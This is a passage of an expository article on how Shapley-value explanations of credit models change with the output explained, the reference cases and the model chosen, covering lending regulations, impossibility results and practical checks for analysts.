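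The choice of references mattered far more than errors in the model. When the researchers replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data and kept the same random references, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. They didn't compare explanations of the score, probability and decision, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of output matters more than the choice of references.

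Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice between the two groups to the lender. The random sample seems closer to the CFPB's first example, which refers to applicants at or slightly above the passing score and doesn't require them to resemble the refused applicant. Using only similar applicants as references can also hide a serious problem if they share it with the refused applicant. In the detailed case, delinquency provided about twice as much evidence of default as revolving credit, given the rest of the record.

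With the random references, the age of the credit file contributed +0.40 to the risk, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had designed the simulation so that young files lowered the risk for people who used a lot of their available credit. A lender with such a model might have to list the age of the file as a reason, because the CFPB requires lenders to give the actual reasons even when their connection to creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. This supports Nair and colleagues' argument for constraining the model beforehand.

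For a refusal notice, the best default seems to be to explain the score relative to a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. This fits the official examples and avoids the jump at the cutoff. The lender should also check whether the leading reasons change when it explains the decision instead of the score, or when it uses other reasonable reference groups. If they do, it should investigate before naming one of them as the main reason in a notice.

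### Recent rules in the United States and Europe

The CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions made with complex algorithms, and the other circular covered the proper use of sample forms. Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

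The bureau has also removed or narrowed three other protections in Regulation B, and two organizations sued over this in October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets objected that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*).

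Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct errors. These duties concern the inputs, so a bank could meet them without choosing whether to explain the score, the probability or the decision.

European law is no more specific about the output. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. It doesn't mention a scale or an attribution method.

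A mobile-phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit-rating company had used their personal data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that a company might explain the extent to which a change in the data would have led to a different result. Calculating such changes directly would meet that suggestion better than Shapley values for any of the three outputs.

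### Learning the scale from the data

One could also look for a scale on which the features' contributions add up, instead of choosing between the score and the probability. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) proposes a method for this called sparse isotonic Shapley regression (SISR). SISR is meant to measure each feature's importance to a whole model, so v(S) is typically the model's accuracy when it has only the features in S.

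Ordinary Shapley values are the contributions whose sums fit all the v(S) most closely, under a particular set of weights. SISR fits an increasing function T together with the contributions, so that T(v(S)) is as close as possible to the sum of the contributions of the features in S. It alternates between finding the best T for the current contributions and updating the contributions for the current T, each time setting all but a chosen number of contributions to zero.

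In simulations with ten features, SISR closely recovered six functions, including a square root and a logarithm. Another test used a model of Boston house prices and two measures of accuracy. One was the negative mean squared error, and the other was an increasing transformation of it that gave less weight to large errors. When the measure changed, the distance to employment centers went from a minor feature to the leading one under ordinary Shapley values, and the values for several other features became negative. The SISR results hardly changed.

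This stability is weak evidence that SISR's answer is good. Apart from its starting point, the algorithm uses only the order of the v(S), which an increasing transformation doesn't change, so it should give nearly the same answer for both measures even if that answer is bad.

SISR is not intended for single predictions, but applying it to one could remove some disagreements between the score and the probability. With a single reference, both outputs rank the sets of features in the same order, so SISR would treat the outputs alike. If the score were additive, log-odds would be one scale that fit perfectly.

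With several reference cases, the order can change, and SISR can't resolve the disagreement. Knowing only the bank applicant's income lowers the expected score but raises the expected probability. No increasing function can reverse either change, so a perfect additive fit would still give income a negative attribution for the score and a positive one for the probability.

Some models have no additive scale. In the earlier mortgage example, an additive scale would have to give the mortgage the same contribution at every income, but that contribution would need to be negative for low incomes and positive for high ones. Even where an additive scale exists, a lender would have to explain its units, and a function learned from the data is likely to be harder to explain than log-odds.

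## What the disagreements mean for trust in feature attributions

Kumar and Chandran concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation, and they expected this to hold well beyond the logit and probit models they studied. Their argument has three premises:

1. Shapley's axioms give exactly one set of values for each value function.
2. A trained model doesn't determine the value function.
3. Reasonable value functions for the same model can give a feature opposite signs.

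If all three are true, "the Shapley value of income" has no definite sign until someone specifies the output being explained and the reference cases.

The claim about the axioms is a theorem, but the claim that a model does not determine the value function is easier to dispute. If a model is defined as a function with a single output, the bank's score formula and probability formula are two different models, each with its own explanation. But the bank fitted one set of coefficients and uses it for both, so this definition only turns the choice of output into a choice of model. It also does not settle which reference cases to use. For the same reason, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats the reference data as part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

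The premise about opposite signs is true of the bank's applicant, and the bank has good reasons to use both the probability and the decision. However, in most of Kumar and Chandran's simulated cases, neither feature changed sign. When every relevant output gives a feature the same sign, it is safe to report the sign without naming an output. So the argument makes only some Shapley explanations ambiguous, but nobody can assume that the outputs agree without checking.

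### Different answers to different questions

One could reply that the explanations are all correct because they measure different things. Suppose someone earns 40,000 and two other people earn 10,000 and 100,000. The first person earns less than the others' average of 55,000, but more than their average on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 31,600. These comparisons don't contradict each other, and averaging scores instead of probabilities has the same kind of effect.

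Kumar and Chandran partly accept this, writing that Shapley values for different outputs aren't comparable when the base values differ. But they still find it counterintuitive for signs to disagree when the outputs always rise together, especially since the signs can disagree even when the base values correspond.

The reply successfully defends Shapley values, which aren't inconsistent. But the statement "income counted against this applicant" is still true for the log-odds score and false for the probability. An applicant who asks whether their income counted against them hasn't chosen between the two, and may not know there is a choice.

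The bank can avoid that choice by comparing the applicant with one borrower at a time. Income then has the same sign for both the score and the probability, which differ only in how they combine the two comparisons into one number.

### Disagreements with other causes

Two explanations of the same prediction can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the output:

| What changes | What stays the same | How to remove the disagreement |
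|---|---|---|
| Explained output | Model, case, reference cases | Choose one output |
| Random sample of reference cases | Model, case, output | Use the same reference cases every time |
| Training run | Data, kind of model | Explain only the model in use |
| Kind of model | Data, predicted class | Explain only the model in use |
| Explanation method | Model, case | Choose one method |

More computing power reduces only the error from random sampling. An exact calculation still gives the applicant's income a Shapley value of −0.5 for the score and +0.12 for the probability.

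*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how sampling affects explanations across four datasets and five kinds of model. The researchers explained each predicted probability five times, each with a new random sample of 100 reference cases, and compared all ten pairs of explanations. They counted a pair as disagreeing if its top three features differed by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. For one neural network, the FT-Transformer, between 24% and 49% of pairs disagreed, depending on the dataset. Hardly any pairs differed in the size of their values by more than a similar benchmark, so small changes in the values were enough to reorder the features.

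The 49% came from Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records, where even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The researchers allowed all 1,024 possible subsets of the records' ten features. Each run should therefore have given essentially exact Shapley values, but for a different hundred borrowers. An analyst can remove this disagreement by using the same borrowers every time, or reduce it by using more of them.

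Explanations can be stable across runs and still be based on the wrong comparison. Replacing the reference cases with a summary made by clustering greatly reduced the variation between runs. But in the same loan data, 78% to 90% of those explanations disagreed with the explanation based on the full training set about the top three features.

The researchers also retrained the models with different random seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling in the two smaller datasets and less in the two larger ones.

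### Models that make the same prediction

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares feature rankings from different kinds of model. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and explained only the test cases that all five put in the same class. The rankings were compared in pairs, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana calls substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

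In data on criminal defendants, a tree-based model (XGBoost) and a logistic regression both classified some of the same defendants as high-risk. For those defendants, prior convictions ranked first in XGBoost's explanations, while age ranked first in the logistic regression's.

A second experiment used the same training data for both models in each pair. XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases, but two XGBoost models trained with different seeds never did, and their average correlation was exactly 1. Thackshanaramana considers this the study's central result because it seems to rule out random variation in training as the cause of the disagreement. But XGBoost uses no random sampling at its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. In a separate, more informative comparison in the paper, substantial disagreement occurred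 in 10% of pairs of tree-based models, 34% of pairs of neural networks, and 40% to 49% of pairs that combined different kinds of model.

Some of the disagreement between models could also come from explaining different outputs. The study's setup section lists TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, but doesn't specify which output was explained. With SHAP's defaults, TreeSHAP would explain the log-odds for XGBoost and the probability for a random forest. This difference is unlikely to account for most of the disagreement, though. If KernelSHAP explained the probability, the random forest should have agreed with the logistic regression better than the other tree-based models did, but it agreed slightly worse.

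Correlated features can also make rankings unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test with two correlated features that had equal effects on the outcome. Their order flipped about half the time under each of two TreeSHAP settings. When two features are equally important, any strict ranking of them is close to random.

Explanation methods can also disagree with each other. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors called this the disagreement problem. According to Thackshanaramana, they compared SHAP, gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The methods gave substantially different attributions for the same trained models, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them.

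How much these other disagreements matter depends on what someone wants to know. A bank explaining why it refused a loan can ignore models it didn't use. A researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general has to consider other equally accurate models, because they may rank the features differently even when the researcher has chosen the right output to explain.

### What a sign doesn't tell you

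Even after the bank has chosen an output, a model and a set of reference cases, it is easy to read too much into the sign of a Shapley value.

A feature can have a negative Shapley value even if increasing the feature would raise the output. Income has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the applicant's score because the applicant earns 5,000 less than the reference average, but earning more would raise the score.

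In that example the coefficient shows the true direction, but a more complicated model may have no such coefficient to check. Suppose a model's output is x² − x, the case being explained has x = 1, and two reference cases have x = −0.8 and x = 0.8. The case's output is 0. The reference outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64, so the Shapley value of x is −0.64, even though the output rises with x at x = 1.

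A feature with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the decision. With a cutoff of 0.75, income's Shapley value for the applicant's decision is zero, but earning 1,000 more would turn the refusal into an approval. Létoffé and colleagues give examples of misleading Shapley values even in regression models whose output has no sudden jumps.

The sign of a Shapley value also doesn't establish causation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) trained many models on the same heart-disease data. Greater height went with lower Shapley values in several models that were more accurate than the baseline, while other models, including the baseline, showed the opposite pattern or none. Being tall can't both raise and lower a person's risk in the same way, so at least some of these patterns don't show how height affects the heart.

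Advice about what to change needs even more information, including which features the applicant can change. The missed payment has a negative Shapley value for all three of the bank's outputs, but the applicant can't undo it.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit on what attributions reveal. It considered someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model behaves when that feature changes a little, for example whether the output rises or falls.

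Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value (the efficiency axiom). Second, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

It also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- **The references:** some of the reference values lie outside the small range that the person is asking about.
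- **The model:** it belongs to a class flexible enough to combine the behavior in question within that range with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. Suppose the person wants to tell models that rise near the case from models that fall. If a rule is right about every rising model at least 80% of the time, it will be right about some falling model at most 20% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "rising" at random 80% of the time would do as well.

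The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model predicts a 60% probability of repayment for an applicant who earns 40,000, and the predicted probability rises with income between 35,000 and 45,000. If the average prediction for the reference borrowers is 70%, the Shapley value of income is −0.1. If the model's predictions then change only for incomes outside that range, so that the reference average falls to 50%, the Shapley value becomes +0.1, although the predictions near the applicant are the same. The same changes can be made to a model whose predictions fall with income between 35,000 and 45,000, so any attribution is compatible with any behavior near the case being explained.

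Such results concern the worst case, and real models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than that. One is a calculation for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution is wrong about the direction at least a quarter of the time. (The printed conditions aren't quite sufficient for this. If n is 2 and the only reference value is 0.9, the sign is wrong less than 1% of the time. The result does hold when the reference values average zero.)

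The other is an experiment with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks, explained 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a related method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

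The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage because it assumed that the output would rise with a feature if the feature's attribution was above some threshold. This assumption fails even for the bank's simple score, where income has a negative Shapley value for everyone who earns less than average. For that score, dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average would have recovered the coefficient exactly. But some people do use attributions the way the test did, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. SHAP also did badly on the test of sensitivity, which used only the size of the attribution.

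### Replies to the impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and seeing what the model does. This takes many runs when many features can change at once. They estimate that finding out whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs, if its output can't change faster than the pixels do. By the same formula, one feature would need only about five. If a loan applicant asks about income, running the model a few more times takes less compute than calculating Shapley values and gives a better answer.

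*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) argues that the problem is less the algorithms than what people ask of them. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of other cases, that would still be possible if we knew only the prediction being explained. By this standard, SHAP is never informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can fit any finite sample using regions too small to affect the Shapley values. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

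That is good news for people who explain small trees, but being informative in this sense is a weak requirement. An applicant could learn almost nothing from an explanation that meets it. The proof also relies on a sample larger than the number of final regions in the tree, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million.

A different response is to blame Shapley's linearity axiom. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces several negative results to it, including that of Bilodeau and colleagues. Under linearity, adding a second value function whose Shapley values are all zero doesn't change the explanation, and a great many such functions exist. In the paper's four-player example, the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each of two value functions by a common measure, but the worst possible for their sum.

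They propose dropping linearity and fitting a sum of individual contributions as closely as possible to all the v(S), with a choice of how heavily to penalize large errors. This may produce better rankings, but any method that reduces ten features' 1,024 subsets to ten numbers has to discard a lot of information. It wouldn't settle the bank's disagreement either. With two features, almost every version of their method gives exactly the Shapley values, so income would still be −0.5 for the score and +0.12 for the probability. (The exception is the version that minimizes the sum of absolute errors, whose best fit isn't unique.)

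### Picking the explanation that looks best

An organization could take advantage of the disagreement. If the bank didn't want to tell applicants that a modest income counted against them, it could report correct attributions for the probability, where income counts in the applicant's favor, and leave out those for the score.

There seems to be no documented case of an organization choosing an output for this reason. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, 2023) distinguishes attacking the model or its data to change the explanations from exploiting the explanation step directly. Choosing a convenient output would be the second kind of manipulation.

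The closest experimental evidence concerns the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues use the term "X-hacking" for searching through accurate models until one gives the desired explanation. For each of 23 datasets, they looked for a model that was more accurate than a standard random forest but whose top three features didn't include the forest's most important one. An automated search designed for the purpose found one within an hour for 15 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. They say they have no evidence that anyone does this in practice.

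*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of how much the top features can differ across a set of near-best models. A score of 0.6 means that even the most consistently important feature is among the top features in only 40% of the models.

Choosing which output to explain takes less effort than X-hacking because it needs no new models, and it doesn't change the model's accuracy or predictions. But it offers fewer options, since there are only a few plausible outputs and their explanations often agree. An organization with bad intentions would probably gain more by choosing the reference cases, or by combining several such choices.

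Analysts can report selectively without meaning to, for example by trying two settings and keeping the chart that makes more sense. They may also use a software default without noticing that it determines which explanation they report.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers train many plausible models and check whether the reported explanation is unusual among those models' explanations. They also recommend writing down the analysis plan in advance. Checking whether an output was chosen because its explanation was convenient is much easier, because a reviewer with access to the model can compute explanations of the other outputs. Applicants rarely have that access, so the bank's regulator or auditor would have to do the check.

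### Checks to run

Anyone who can run the model can find out how much a Shapley explanation depends on the output:

1. **Recompute it for each output that matters.** Use the same reference cases every time, and calculate the values directly instead of rescaling finished score values. Repeating the calculation with a second sample of reference cases shows whether a difference could be due to sampling.
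2. **Flag every feature whose sign changes.** Don't describe such a feature as helping or hurting unless the same sentence names the output.
3. **Compare the case with individual reference cases.** If a feature helps in some comparisons and hurts in others, report how many there are of each and how large they are.
4. **Report sizes as well as ranks.** Two features that are nearly tied can swap places for trivial reasons.
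5. **Change the feature and run the model again** before saying what would happen if it were different.

For the bank's applicant, with a cutoff of 0.75, the first three checks give these Shapley values:

| | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, compared with the borrower earning 70,000 | −3 | −0.20 | −0.5 |
| Income, compared with the borrower earning 20,000 | +2 | +0.45 | +0.5 |
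| **Income, average** | −0.5 | +0.12 | 0 |
| Missed payment, compared with the borrower earning 70,000 | −0.6 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Missed payment, compared with the borrower earning 20,000 | −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| **Missed payment, average** | −0.6 | −0.09 | −0.5 |

The missed payment counts against the applicant in every row and column, so the bank can state this without qualification. It has to qualify what it says about income, because income counts against the applicant compared with the richer borrower and in the applicant's favor compared with the poorer one. The average of the two comparisons depends on the output.

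Income and the missed payment rank differently for the score and the probability, but their contributions are fairly close in size for both outputs. Income makes up 45% of the total absolute contribution for the score and 59% for the probability. If the applicant earned 39,000 instead of 40,000, the two features would tie for the score. A chart that showed only their order would therefore exaggerate the disagreement. For the decision, however, the missed payment's share is 100%, a difference too large to explain as a near-tie.

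With hundreds of reference cases, nobody will read every comparison, but fragile signs can be spotted from two totals per feature, the sum of its positive single-reference values and the sum of its negative ones. If the totals nearly cancel, a different output or a slightly different sample could reverse the sign of the average.
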